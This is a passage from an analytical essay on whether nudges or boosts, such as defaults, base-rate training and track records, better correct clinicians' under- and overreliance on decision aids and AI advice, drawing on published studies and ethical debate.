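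The table gives the estimated share of problems that a student with average school mathematics grades would solve.

| Course | Before | Straight after | About eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts with a double tree | 15% | 72% | 57% |
| Tree of probabilities | 15% | 58% | 38% |
| Counts alone | 15% | 56% | 34% |
| Counts with a unit square | 15% | 54% | 33% |
| No course | 15% | 26% | 25% |

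Students who took no course also improved, presumably through practice, so each course should be judged by its lead over that group. The double-tree course led by 46 points immediately after training and by 32 points eight weeks later. The lead of the course that used counts alone fell from 30 points to 9, and was no longer detectable among the law students. Its effect lasted far less well than the one in the 2001 study.

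Counts alone also did no better than the school method, which used no counts. The diagram seems to matter as much as the counts, provided students can still draw it. Right after the course, 79% of the double-tree group drew the diagram in their notes, and eight weeks later 50% still drew it with counts. In the unit-square group, the share fell from 58% to 22%.

These scores may understate what students had learned, because an answer counted as correct only if it was within half a percentage point of the exact figure. In the cancer example, "about half" would be marked wrong, though it is accurate enough for deciding whether to talk to a patient. However, students who took the course in counts alone still made the most relevant error, confusing the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, about as often as students who had no course. The courses with diagrams reduced this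 error more.

### From the textbook to the ward

Some of the law students' problems were about decision aids. In one, facial-recognition software looks for banned football fans, who make up 0.5% of the people it scans. It recognises 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, so 28.67% of its alarms are correct. Another problem used COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. But no student had to decide whether to stop someone the software had flagged, and none had already formed an opinion of that person that the software contradicted.

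The written problems supply all the figures and require only the calculation. A doctor using a real aid has to notice that the base rate matters, find it and the aid's error rates, do the calculation during a busy shift, and act on the result. Someone could become very good at the written problems and still dismiss every alarm on the ward because the last three were false.

Few studies seem to have tested whether people who learn to solve these problems then rely on aids more appropriately. Base-rate training is well supported as a way to teach the calculation, but it remains a plausible, largely untested remedy for underreliance. A hospital could test it by training a random half of its doctors, giving all of them the same aid, and comparing how often the two groups accept correct and false alarms.

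### Lessons about AI

Other courses teach people how AI systems work and where they fail, and researchers have tested how some of these affect reliance. Chiang and Yin gave people a brief lesson on how a machine-learning model may perform differently on different data. The lesson reduced overreliance when the model was used on data unlike its training data. In a 2022 study of machine-learning literacy, the same researchers concluded that tutorials in a suitable form "can help some people rely on ML models more appropriately" (quoted in He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, *Knowing About Knowing*, 2023). Lu and colleagues also interpret this literature as showing that such lessons have worked only for people with certain characteristics.

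Teaching people about an aid's failures can easily make underreliance worse. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether practice at debugging an AI system would help 234 people judge its advice. The practice lowered their reliance on the system without making that reliance more appropriate, possibly because they saw its weaknesses so early. A course made up of a sepsis score's worst mistakes would be a poor choice for a doctor who already trusts the score too little. She needs to see the kinds of case in which the score is better than she is, as well as those in which it isn't.

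### Lessons about oneself

If a doctor relies too little on an aid because she overrates her own judgement, teaching her about her own ability may help more than teaching her about the aid. Gaole He and colleagues tested this with 249 people who answered difficult logic questions, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right two-thirds of the time. After the first six questions, everyone estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

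| First six questions | Overrated themselves | Judged themselves accurately | Underrated themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 27% | 58% | 65% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 27% | 41% | 67% |
| Final answers correct | 45% | 61% | 72% |

People who overrated themselves rejected most of the correct advice, which fits the idea that overconfidence causes underreliance. But they also gave up most of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong, and we wouldn't expect that from simple overconfidence. The grouping method may explain some of this. The researchers compared each person's estimate with her score on the same six questions, so anyone who happened to do badly was more likely to count as overrating herself.

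About half of the participants then took a tutorial in which they answered four more questions, saw the correct answers and read explanations of their mistakes. Among the 50 who had overrated themselves, acceptance of correct advice rose from 24% to 36%, and the share who kept their own correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from 29% to 52%. Among the 37 who had underrated themselves, acceptance of correct advice fell from 68% to 45%, and the share who kept their own correct answers when the AI was wrong fell from 72% to 30%. Their final accuracy fell from 73% to 55%.

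He and colleagues suggest that the second group learned they were better than they had thought and began to feel superior to the AI. Luck could produce much the same pattern. Someone who does unusually well on six questions is likely to have underrated herself, and she will usually do less well on the next six even without a tutorial. The opposite holds for someone who does unusually badly. These before-and-after figures cover only people who took the tutorial, so they can't separate its effect from luck. The researchers found no significant difference in reliance or accuracy on the last six questions between everyone who had taken the tutorial and everyone who hadn't.

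The tutorial may still have helped people judge their own performance. Those who had misjudged their scores were off by an average of 1.67 questions before it and 1.14 after, although luck would also shrink that error. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) also explored the idea in three studies. The first examined whether people whose confidence better matched their accuracy relied on AI more appropriately, the second compared three ways of correcting confidence, and the third added such correction to decisions made with AI advice. The correction had both benefits and limits. A hospital that wants to try this approach should probably start by finding out which of its doctors overrate themselves, because a lesson that lowers one doctor's confidence may raise another's.

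### Training physicians to use AI

Recent trials with physicians come closer to real practice, but they don't isolate the effect of training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial of 60 licensed physicians in Pakistan that ran from December 2024 to May 2025. All of them had been trained to use language models before the researchers randomly gave some of them access to one for a set of diagnoses. The training lasted at least ten hours and covered using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the answers, according to the trial plan that Akhtar registered as *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*. Physicians with access to the model reasoned better than those without it.

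In an earlier trial, run in late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some American physicians access to a language model without a course of this kind (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Access did not make their diagnoses more accurate, HCPLive reported in *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy*. Training might explain why the physicians in Pakistan gained more, but so might the newer model, the different cases or the different physicians. To find out, researchers would have to give the same model to trained and untrained physicians in one trial.

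Bad advice can still mislead physicians who have been trained. In another trial in Pakistan, between June and August 2025, the researchers deliberately put errors into some of the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians who saw the faulty advice made worse diagnoses than those who saw advice without errors, even though they were free to ignore it. Here too, all the physicians had been trained, so the trial can't show whether training made them more or less vulnerable. But it does show that a hospital can't count on a completed course to prevent overreliance.

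Under amendments to the EU's AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), providers and deployers of AI systems must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. They do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

### What limits training

A 32-minute course for 400 doctors would take about 213 hours of their working time, which is modest. But if doctors forget as quickly as Steib and colleagues' students did, the hospital will have to repeat the course, and nobody has established how often. Regular use might maintain the skill without a refresher, but only for doctors who do the calculation instead of glancing at the alarm.

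Motivation may be a bigger obstacle. The students in that study were volunteers who received about $75 each for completing all three tests. A doctor at the end of a shift has less reason to concentrate, and one who overrates her own judgement has little reason to sign up. A voluntary course could therefore miss many of the people who underrely most on aids. Making the course compulsory would reach them, but they might not take an interest in it.

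Those who do attend won't benefit equally. Students with better school grades in mathematics generally learned more, except with the double tree, which helped strong and weak students about equally right after the course. Eight weeks later, however, the stronger students seemed to have kept more of what they learned. Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge that boosts can widen existing inequalities in this way. A hospital could reduce the problem by choosing the double tree and testing its doctors some weeks after the course to see who needs more help.

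Herzog and Hertwig also warn against making individuals responsible for problems that others could fix. If a score's display gives only its detection rate, the hospital can train every doctor to work out what a flag means, or it can print that about 8 of every 17 flagged patients die within six months. Printing the figure costs much less and helps doctors who would have forgotten the training. Training is more useful when nobody has done the calculation for them, as when a vendor advertises a new tool by its detection rate alone, when a patient's risk is far from the average, or when the base rate has changed since the hospital printed the figure.

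## What do direct comparisons of nudges and boosts show?

Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing a nudge with a boost as ways to correct underreliance on decision aids, either for medical scores or for AI advice in general. A hospital choosing between a pre-ticked box (a nudge) and a course on base rates (a boost) would want a trial that tested each on similar doctors using the same aid. Researchers have, however, compared nudges with boosts for cleaning hands, saving electricity, insuring a house and choosing between gambles.

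### Effects at once and effects that last

The comparison closest to the doctor's work is *Improving hand hygiene in hospitals* (van Roekel, Reinhard and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2021), which tested posters, flyers and an email meant to get nurses to clean their hands more often. The study took place on three wards of a Dutch hospital in spring 2019. On one ward, the nudge used the words "in good hands" to present hand cleaning as part of caring for the patient instead of as a chore. On another, the boost gave facts about infections, such as that one patient in 20 catches one in hospital. The third ward received neither.

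A trained observer recorded how often nurses cleaned their hands when they should have. The observer did this twice before the posters went up, once while they were up, and once a week later, after they had been taken down. The rates below are calculated from the coefficients in the researchers' statistical models.

| Ward | First count | Second count | Posters up | Posters removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
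| Nudge | 52% | 53% | 89% | 75% |
| Boost | 48% | 56% | 77% | 80% |
| No posters | 57% | 44% | 55% | 61% |

At first, the nudge raised the rate by 36 points and the boost raised it by 21. After the posters came down, the rate fell by 14 points on the nudge ward and rose slightly on the boost ward. Proponents of boosting predict this pattern, but the evidence for it is very weak. The final rates, 75% and 80%, are five points apart. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take about 1,100 observations on each ward, and the last count had 67 across all three wards. Judging by the study's standard errors, even the fall on the nudge ward could be due to chance. With the posters gone, neither ward's improvement was statistically significant compared with the ward that never had any.

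Each intervention also had only one ward, so a new supervisor or an outbreak of infection there would look like an effect of the poster. The observer could see which poster was up. Van Roekel and colleagues call their finding about persistence tentative.

A longer trial ran for 29 weeks in Swedish student dormitories in 2021 and 2022. It compared nudging and boosting in people's homes, as *Boosting or nudging energy consumption?* (Caballero and Ploner, 2022) had done online. All 65 students in the analysis could see their own electricity use and look up tips for reducing it. The nudged group also got a graph comparing them with the average participant, a pledge to save 10% and a bar showing their progress. The boosted group had stickers on the stove, the fridge and the bathroom door, with codes that led to a new tip each week.

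Over the whole period, the boosted students used 6.3% less electricity than students who had only the basic information, while the nudged students used 20.4% more. The difference between the boosted and nudged groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the students with basic information. The boosted group was already using less than the nudged group in the first four weeks, when it had seen few of the tips. The researchers had no readings from before the trial, so the groups may have differed from the start.

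There was little sign that the boost had built a competence. Boosted students felt more confident about saving energy by the end, but they did not score significantly higher than the others on a quiz about it. They also did not use less hot water during the first 12 weeks, when the tips covered only electricity. The measurements stopped when the interventions did, so the trial can't show whether any effects would have lasted.

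Other evidence suggests that the effects of nudges and boosts fade at very different speeds. Van Roekel and colleagues cite work by Allcott and Rogers in which people kept responding to reports on their energy use for two years, and the effect wore off gradually once the reports stopped. Boosts can fade faster. In Steib and colleagues' study, the course that taught counts without a diagram lost most of its lead within about eight weeks.

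How well a nudge's effect lasts after its removal also depends on whether people make the choice once or repeatedly. An employee enrolled in a pension plan by default stays enrolled if the employer later drops the default. A doctor makes a new choice for every patient, so a pre-ticked box works only while it stays on her screen, unless she has formed a habit.

### When the right choice depends on numbers

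It is nearly always better to have clean hands, and most people would be happy to use less electricity. Deciding whether to follow a risk score is more like deciding whether to insure a house or accept a gamble, because the right choice depends on the odds.

In *Comparing the Effects of Behaviorally-Informed Interventions on Flood Insurance Demand*, Bradt (2019) asked 320 people to imagine owning a house on the American coast with a 1% chance each year of a flood that would cause $75,000 of damage, an expected loss of $62.50 a month. The boost was a short lesson on reading probabilities as frequencies, followed by the risk written as "1% (or 1 in 100)". One nudge added the 30-year chance of a flood, about 26%. A second, emotional nudge gave the same figure with pictures of floods and details of recent hurricane damage.

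People who had no intervention would pay an average of $58.30 a month for insurance. The emotional nudge raised this to $71.46, the 30-year figure alone made little difference, and the boost lowered it to $49.63. Bradt suggests that the boost may have drawn attention to how small the risk was.

On this evidence, Bradt mildly favours nudges for flood insurance, because the aim was to increase demand. But more demand doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. The average offer was $4.20 below the expected loss with no intervention, $8.96 above it with the emotional nudge, and $12.87 below it with the boost. These gaps don't prove that anyone was wrong, since a cautious person may sensibly pay more than the expected loss. But the results show that a boost can reduce the behaviour its designers want to encourage. Similarly, if a hospital teaches its doctors to judge a score, some of them may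 use it less.

*Optimising nudges and boosts for financial decisions under uncertainty* (Franklin, Folke and Ruggeri, 2019) reports the comparison most relevant to decision aids. Participants, 1,009 in the United States and 414 in Serbia, chose between a certain sum and a gamble, such as $200 or a 25% chance of $910. In this example, the gamble has the higher expected value (0.25 × $910 = $227.50). One nudge showed the expected values beside the options, and another showed which option was more popular. The boost taught participants to calculate expected values, told them to choose the option with the higher one, and required them to solve three practice problems before continuing.

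Among the Americans, the boost worked best when the options were gains, and the printed values worked best when they were losses. Most of the people who benefited had earlier chosen the worse option in a similar problem. Those who had already chosen the better option for gains did worse after the boost than similar people who had no help. In Serbia, the interventions clearly improved choices only for gains. The Serbian participants also faced a gain with a small amount of real money at stake. There, 46% of those who had the boost chose the better option, compared with 24% of those who saw the printed values and 28% of those who had no help, but this was a single choice.

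A hospital faces a similar choice between printing an alarm's positive predictive value and teaching doctors to work it out. The Serbian result suggests that a printed figure may do little for someone who doesn't know how to use it. However, the boost also told people which option to choose, and that instruction may have mattered more than the skill. The experiment couldn't separate the two, because the gamble was always better for gains and the certain sum was always better for losses. Someone who grasped that pattern could get everything right without calculating anything. Neither this experiment nor Bradt's tested people again later.

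### How the labels affect the result

Researchers have classified plain information as a boost, a nudge, or neither. Bradt counts "1 in 100" as part of a boost and "26% over 30 years" as a nudge, although both describe the same risk (1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26%). Franklin and colleagues call printed expected values a nudge. An electricity experiment with 77 households in Monaco used information as the boost, while the experiment in the Swedish dormitories gave it to everyone as a neutral baseline.

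These choices can affect whether nudges or boosts appear more effective. Printed expected values could reasonably count as a short-term boost, since a boost can work through the way information is presented. In that case, boosts would have ranked first for both gains and losses in the American experiment.

The hand hygiene posters are hard to classify too. Herzog and Hertwig list the infection poster among their examples of boosts, but nurses already knew that poor hygiene spreads infection. Van Roekel and colleagues accept that the infection poster worked partly by making information prominent, which is a common nudging technique. The nudge poster also listed the five moments when nurses should clean their hands.

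The boost poster included a message that better hygiene had halved infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, in two American hospitals. Proponents of boosting warn against relative figures like this one. The trial therefore compared two posters and is a weak test of whether building competence works better than changing how a choice is presented.

### What carries over to decision aids

The Dutch trial shows that a simple change to the surroundings of busy hospital staff can quickly affect what they do, but its measure of success does not suit a decision aid. A nurse is right to clean her hands at every required moment, but a doctor who follows every recommendation repeats the aid's mistakes. None of these trials measured whether people could tell good advice from bad, because none gave people advice that was sometimes wrong.

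The obstacles also differ. In interviews before the Dutch trial, nurses called the protocol long and burdensome and wondered why they had to follow it so strictly, but outright opposition was never the only reason for ignoring it. A reminder of why hygiene matters may be enough for these nurses. A doctor who dismisses a sepsis alarm has usually looked at the patient and reached a different conclusion, and a poster gives her no reason to think she is wrong.

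A useful trial for decision aids would randomly assign doctors to a default, a boost, both or neither. It would include cases that the aid gets wrong and continue for some months after the default was removed. The group given both would show whether the boost helps doctors resist a wrong default, or whether the default makes them stop using what they learned.

### Interventions that combine both

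Outside such trials, organisations often use the two methods together. In the Pennsylvania cancer trial, for example, clinicians who had already had training received reminders. *Combining nudges and boosts to increase precautionary saving* (2022) describes a large randomised trial at a commercial bank. The researchers added several nudges and boosts to the application form for a savings account and designed a marketing message that explained how risks add up over time. These changes increased the number of people who opened an account by 25% to 40%, and some of the effects were concentrated among low-income households. That is encouraging, given the worry that boosts mainly help people who are already well off, but the overall figure doesn't show which component caused the increase.

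Combined interventions can also affect one another. In the Monaco experiment, information helped households save more electricity when paired with a modest target than with an ambitious one.

For AI advice, the most common mixture of nudging and boosting is a step that makes people think before they see the answer. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) tested such a step in *Thinking Twice*, with 130 people and two puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong first answer. One group had no help. A second could click on ready-made questions to ChatGPT from the start. A third had the chance to answer alone first, then saw the puzzle again with the same questions available.

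| Group | Correct answers | Questions to ChatGPT per person |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 33% | none |
| ChatGPT from the start | 49% | 0.63 |
| Own answer first, then ChatGPT | 67% (38% before help) | 1.33 |

ChatGPT's replies were always right, so many people in the middle group missed good advice they could have had with one click. Answering first doubled the number of questions people asked. Hussein Keke and colleagues think answering first helps people notice a conflict between their own answer and the AI's, which makes them think more carefully. But these participants may have done better simply because they had two attempts at each puzzle.

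This is a promising remedy for people who don't consult an aid at all. But researchers can't detect overreliance with an aid that is never wrong, and answering first increased overreliance in Spillner and colleagues' experiment.

The researchers call their method a nudge, and they let people skip the first step so that the method would still count as one. But if their explanation is correct, it works by getting people to reason, which is how boosts are supposed to work. It doesn't teach people anything new, and they may stop reflecting once the extra step is removed. A prompt to reflect may therefore engage people's reasoning without leaving them more competent, whereas the usual division between nudges and boosts is based on the assumption that the two go together.

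### Published rules for choosing

*When to consider boosting* (Hertwig, 2017) offers six rules for choosing between a boost and a nudge. The first four set requirements that no other advantage can offset, while the last two, on lasting behaviour and side effects, describe advantages and disadvantages to weigh against others. The table applies the rules to the sepsis score that the doctor in the outpatient clinic underuses.

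| Question | Hertwig's rule | The sepsis score |
|---|---|---|
| Do people lack the ability or motivation to learn? | If so, a nudge is probably more efficient | Doctors can learn, but those who overrate themselves may not want to |
| Are people's goals unknown, varied or in conflict? | If so, a boost causes fewer errors | All want to catch sepsis, but they may disagree about how many needless tests that justifies |
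| Does the nudge work only if people don't notice it? | If so, it is paternalistic and hard to reverse | A ticked box is in plain view |
| Might whoever designs the choice have other interests? | If so, a boost protects people better | A software vendor might want the score to look well used |
| Should the behaviour last and carry over to other settings? | If so, a boost is preferable | Yes, since doctors will use other aids |
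| Is there a serious danger of unexpected side effects? | If so, consider the other method | Either method could have them |

The rule about goals needs some adapting because the clinic's doctors have similar goals but their patients differ. Hertwig reasons that a default suits the average person and leads to errors for others who don't opt out. Someone may sensibly want one cancer test and refuse another, for example, so a nudge towards all screening would serve her badly. In the clinic, a box ticked for everyone is right for most patients but wrong for some of those on the drug that makes the heart race. The same reasoning therefore favours a boost when the aid's errors fall in groups that a doctor can learn to recognise, but supports one less strongly when the errors look random to her.

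As an example of a side effect, Hertwig describes a person who chooses a salad because of the cafeteria's layout and then feels free to eat more in the evening. Similarly, a doctor who has let the box order a blood test might feel that she has done enough and examine the patient less carefully. A boost could also misfire, as it did for flood insurance, if doctors learned mainly that most of the alarms are false.

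On balance, these rules favour a boost for the sepsis score, unless the doctors using it are unwilling to learn. But Hertwig wrote them mainly for people making choices about their own lives. They do not account for how much better the aid is than its users, or how much harm users will do while they are still learning. Both matter for the sepsis score, because a missed alarm can kill a patient.

Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Feufel (2018), in *Toward a Framework for Selecting Behavioural Policies*, start from how each method works and ask what conditions it needs to succeed. In the version that van Roekel and colleagues adapted for their trial, a nudge depends mainly on a stable trigger, and a boost on people who are motivated and able to learn. The ticked box may not meet its condition, because a sepsis alarm is a precaution that often proves unnecessary, like the default that Roth and colleagues'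 participants learned to reject. The course may not meet its condition either, if the doctors who most need it stay away. A hospital can check both conditions on a small scale before committing, by recording whether doctors untick the box more often over time and whether those who dismiss the most correct alarms sign up for the course.

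## Is boosting a more legitimate way to change trust than nudging?

Even if the ticked box and the panel of past results led to the same number of correct diagnoses, many people would feel that the hospital had treated the doctor better by showing her the panel. Proponents of boosting have tried to explain why, but their critics reply that a hospital can mislead its doctors with a boost or treat them fairly with a nudge, and that either method can leave patients to bear the consequences.

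### The case for boosts

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The designer of a boost has to state its aim, while a nudge can work on someone who never learns what it is for.
2. A boost needs the person's cooperation, so she can refuse it by not taking part.
3. A boost works through reasons and skills that she can examine for herself.
4. A boost does not depend on a well-meaning designer, because she applies what she learns to her own goals.

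If all four are true, a boost leaves the person in charge of what she believes and does, and a nudge may not.

Herzog and Hertwig support the third premise by citing the economist Amartya Sen, who holds that free people must be able to subject their choices and values to "reasoned scrutiny". They find nudging ethically problematic by that standard because it seldom requires or encourages such scrutiny. A doctor who has studied the score's results can explain to a patient why she ordered a test, whereas one who followed the score because the box was already ticked may be unable to.

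The fourth premise is partly about who has to justify the intervention. According to Grüne-Yanoff, in *Boosts vs. Nudges from a Welfarist Perspective*, nudgers and boosters both judge what is good for people by those people's own considered attitudes. But a nudge works whether or not the person understands it, agrees with it or takes part in it, so the nudger has to justify it.

Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig (2016) asked whether the research behind boosting and nudging supports the assumptions each approach needs. They found gaps for both, and larger ones for nudging. Nudgers have to know what people want, mean well and make fewer mistakes than the people they nudge, yet research on bias gives little reason to think that policymakers are exempt from it. This is a good reason for nudgers to be modest, but it isn't a moral argument in itself, because a policy can fit its theory and still be morally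 wrong.

Hertwig and colleagues add that people who had no say in a change may drift back to their old behaviour, compensate for it elsewhere or rebel, and that institutions lose trust when they don't listen. Their main example is the COVID-19 pandemic in Britain. The government delayed its stay-at-home measures partly because it feared that the public would tire of them, but most people kept to them despite the hardship. In autumn 2021, more than 90% of White Britons had been vaccinated, compared with about 60% of Black Britons, and distrust of the health services was one cause of the gap. Going to Black communities and responding to their concerns was highly effective.

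These examples show that trust matters and that officials can underestimate people, but none compares a nudge with a boost, and a stay-at-home order is neither. Doctors might well resent discovering that their managers had quietly ticked a box for them, but we can't learn from the pandemic how many would.

### When the aid is bad

The case for boosts implies that evidence about an aid should raise reliance on a good aid and lower it on a bad one, whereas a default raises reliance on both.

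Suppose a sepsis score is poor. Out of 100 patients, the doctor and the score are both right about 50, only the doctor is right about 20, only the score is right about 10, and both are wrong about the other 20. The doctor alone would get 70 right, and the score alone would get 60. If she switches to the score's answer in a fifth of their disagreements, regardless of who is right, she gets 70 + 2 − 4 = 68. If a default raises her switching to 90%, she gets 70 + 9 − 18 = 61, seven fewer than before. If she instead sees an honest track record and decides to ignore the score, she gets 70, two more than before.

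This result depends on the record being honest. Suppose the vendor of the poor score checks it on 20 patients every month. The score has about a 5% chance of getting at least 16 of them right in any given month, and about a 47% chance of doing so at least once in a year. The vendor can then print that month's result in a brochure and truthfully report 80% accuracy. A doctor who knows that she is right 70% of the time will conclude that she should follow the score. She has cooperated, considered a reason and made up her own mind, but she now relies on a tool that is less accurate than she is.

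Proponents of boosting could answer that this brochure isn't a boost, because the vendor hid its real aim. That seems right, but it means a doctor can't assume she is being boosted just because someone shows her figures. Honest evidence can also fail to lower reliance. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, most students still took advice from an assistant they had seen fail repeatedly.

A hospital can also make a default depend on the aid's quality. For example, it could test the score on 200 of its own patients with known diagnoses, and tick the box only if the score gets at least 150 right. A score that is right 60% of the time would pass less than once in 10,000 attempts. Reliance would then depend on the evidence, although the hospital would have weighed it rather than the doctor. A doctor who takes the tick to mean that someone has checked the score would be correct, at least until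 the score's accuracy changed.

The vendor's brochure would therefore expose patients to a bad score more than the hospital's default would. The claim about good and bad aids holds for an honest record and an unconditional default, but not for every boost and nudge.

### Whether the labels mark a moral difference

Sims and Müller (2018), in *Nudge versus Boost: A Distinction without a Normative Difference*, object to judging an intervention by its type. They argue that any way of separating nudges from boosts that would determine which interventions are permissible must be circular. They consider two ways of drawing the line, by typical examples and by causal mechanism.

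The panel of past results is hard to classify. It informs the doctor, as a course does, but like a default, it was put in front of her by someone who wants her to use the score. If we call an honest panel a boost and a selective one a nudge because the selective one is manipulative, we have used a moral judgement to choose the labels, so we can't then use the labels to support that judgement.

It is also hard to separate boosts from nudges by their causal mechanisms. Boosts are supposed to work through people's competence, and nudges through their cognitive weaknesses. But a panel intended as a boost may lead a doctor to follow the score because its bar is green and hers is red, and she may accept a default, which is a nudge, because she has good grounds for thinking that the hospital tested it. We could find out which mechanism is at work only by studying that doctor. We would still have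 to decide which habits of mind are weaknesses, since accepting an institution's recommendation can be lazy or sensible.

Bovens (2025), in *The ethics of boost*, similarly concludes that whether a policy is acceptable depends on its details and setting. He thinks academics invented these labels to market their ideas. Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *A reply to Luc Bovens*, answer that a label can stand for a coherent set of principles and remind policymakers of the values involved. That is a reasonable defence of using the labels, but it doesn't address Sims and Müller's claim that labels can't settle what is permissible.

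The four premises are still useful as questions about any intervention. Has the designer stated the intervention's aim? Can the user refuse it? Are the reasons it gives her good? Would it still serve her and her patients if the designer had other interests? A hospital can answer all four without first deciding whether the intervention is a nudge or a boost.

### Sunstein's defence of nudges

Sunstein begins his defence by noting that designers can seldom avoid influencing a choice. Even if the hospital required the doctor to choose every time, the order of the options might still sway her. The same applies to boosts, because whoever compiles a track record has to decide which cases to include, what period to cover and which figure to print largest.

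This is a strong reply to anyone who objects to all influence. It helps less in deciding which influences are acceptable, because a hospital that has to set the box one way or the other can do so for the patient's benefit or the vendor's. A hospital that knows what a default does is responsible for its effects, even if it left the vendor's setting unchanged.

Sunstein also denies that nudges have to be covert, and a ticked box is in plain view. Hertwig and Ryall (2019), in *Nudge versus Boost: Agency Dynamics under Libertarian Paternalism*, list the safeguards that Sunstein and Thaler relied on, including transparency, an easy way to opt out, and a rule against policies that officials would be unwilling to defend in public. This last rule works well for decision aids. A hospital could readily tell the public that it ticked the box because the score had outperformed its doctors on 200 patients,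 while a vendor would be more reluctant to say that it did so because it earns a fee for every test.

Being able to opt out protects people less than it seems to. Thaler and Sunstein see individual self-interest as a check on bad planners, but a doctor will untick the box only if she has a reason to doubt the recommendation, and the box doesn't give her one. Hertwig and Ryall point out that even when people can see a nudge, they typically can't see why it works. The doctor can see the tick, but she may not know who put it there or that it makes her more likely to agree.

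### Who bears the cost

Bovens uses breast cancer screening to raise a harder problem for boosts. He describes a graphic that shows what happens to 200 women with and without screening. Without screening, four of them die of breast cancer. With screening, three die, but three others go through treatment for a cancer that would never have threatened their lives.

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) declined to publish the graphic, although its leaflet gives these main figures in words and puts the national totals at 1,300 lives saved and 4,000 needless treatments a year. Bovens suggests the NHS might have feared that the graphic would put women off screening. If clearer information leads some women to decline screening, more of them will die, so he concludes that we may sometimes want to "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

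Hertwig and colleagues first reply that the graphic leaves out false alarms, which cause psychological and medical harm. This doesn't remove the conflict Bovens describes, because adding false alarms would make screening look even less attractive. Their second reply is better. Women differ in how they weigh a small chance of being saved against a larger chance of needless treatment, and those who decline screening take the risk themselves, so they should not have to leave the decision to institutions with interests of their own.

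The doctor with the sepsis score is in a different position because her patients take the risk. They may want a doctor who understands her tools, but they have no reason to accept worse care so that she can form her own opinion of the score. In the earlier invented example of a good score, she got 74 diagnoses in 100 right with no remedy, 83 with the default and 85 after the boost. For every 100 patients she sees before the boost takes effect, she makes nine fewer correct diagnoses than she would have with the default. Afterwards she makes two more per 100, so it takes 450 patients to make up for those nine, and the patients who benefit are not the ones who received worse care.

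The doctor has a claim of her own, however, because she answers for the decision. If she accepts a wrong recommendation, the hospital, the patient's family and perhaps a court will ask her why. It would be unfair to steer her towards accepting recommendations without showing her the evidence she needs to judge them, and then hold her responsible for accepting a wrong one.

Boosts can also move responsibility onto people who shouldn't carry it. Herzog and Hertwig cite companies that encouraged education as an alternative to regulation. Credit card companies campaigned for personal finance lessons in schools, and the fossil fuel lobby promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint. Similarly, a vendor could respond to complaints about a poor score by offering a course on its limitations. Later errors would then look like the fault of doctors who hadn't applied what they were taught.

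Bovens makes a related criticism of both methods, drawing on Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who argue that policies aimed at individuals, whether nudges or boosts, crowd out changes to the surrounding system. If the score counts a drug's effect as a sign of infection, the vendor could correct the score. That would help every doctor who uses it, without any of them first having to change how much they trust it.

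Effort is a problem for nudges too. Herzog and Hertwig point out that opting out requires some understanding and motivation. A junior doctor on a busy night may find it harder than a consultant would to overrule the hospital's apparent advice, even though both can untick the box with the same click.

### Why a tool's owner may withhold a boost

The best support for the fourth premise comes from Hertwig and Ryall, who built a mathematical model of a policymaker with its own interests. In the model, a person repeatedly chooses between two options. She gains if she picks the one that suits her, and the policymaker gains if she picks the one it prefers. Their preferences agree in some situations and conflict in others. She also has a bias that lets the policymaker steer her.

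In each round, the policymaker can leave her alone, nudge her or boost her. The boost is free and always works. It permanently removes her bias, so the policymaker can no longer nudge her.

If nudges work in every situation, and the two sides' preferences conflict in one kind of situation but not the other, the policymaker never boosts. A nudge gets the policymaker what it wants in both kinds of situation, while a boost does so only when the two sides agree. Nudging also has what economists call option value, because a policymaker that nudges today can still boost tomorrow, but one that boosts today can't go back.

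Hertwig and Ryall illustrate this with an elderly man whose symptoms mean cancer in 5% of cases and colitis, an inflammation of the bowel, in the rest. A test identifies either disease correctly 90% of the time. Because cancer is rare, a result that indicates cancer is right only 32% of the time:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.14 = 32%

The man wants conventional treatment for cancer but natural remedies for colitis. The policymaker usually favours an effective drug for colitis and wants to avoid expensive cancer treatment that would barely prolong his life.

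| What the policymaker does | How often the man makes the choice that suits him |
|---|---|
| Leaves him alone, so he ignores the base rate and trusts the test | 90% |
| Boosts him, so he takes the base rate into account | 95% |
| Nudges him towards its own preferences | 10% |

The policymaker may behave like this not out of selfishness but because it sincerely believes the man would be glad of the drug once he had taken it. The figures also depend on treating all mistakes as equally bad. The boosted man always chooses natural remedies, so the mistakes he makes 5% of the time are all untreated cancers. A patient who cared more about avoiding that kind of mistake might prefer to trust the test.

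The owner of a decision aid can easily be in the policymaker's position. Suppose a vendor earns a fee for each blood test that its score recommends, and that of every 100 recommendations, 95 are good for the patient and 5 are not. With the box ticked, the doctor orders all 100 tests. If a free course taught her to recognise the five bad recommendations, the vendor would lose five fees. The vendor therefore has a reason not to offer the course, even though its interests match the patients' in 95% of cases.

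The vendor can earn more by boosting than by nudging if the nudge often fails. Suppose the doctor distrusts the score and unticks the box for 10 of the 95 patients who need the test. The default now brings in 90 fees, while a course that taught her to accept all the good recommendations and reject the bad ones would bring in 95. Hertwig and Ryall's policymaker may also choose to boost when nudges fail and both sides want the same thing, if the gain outweighs the power it loses. Underreliance can give an owner a reason to educate its users, but only if the owner can't overcome it by nudging.

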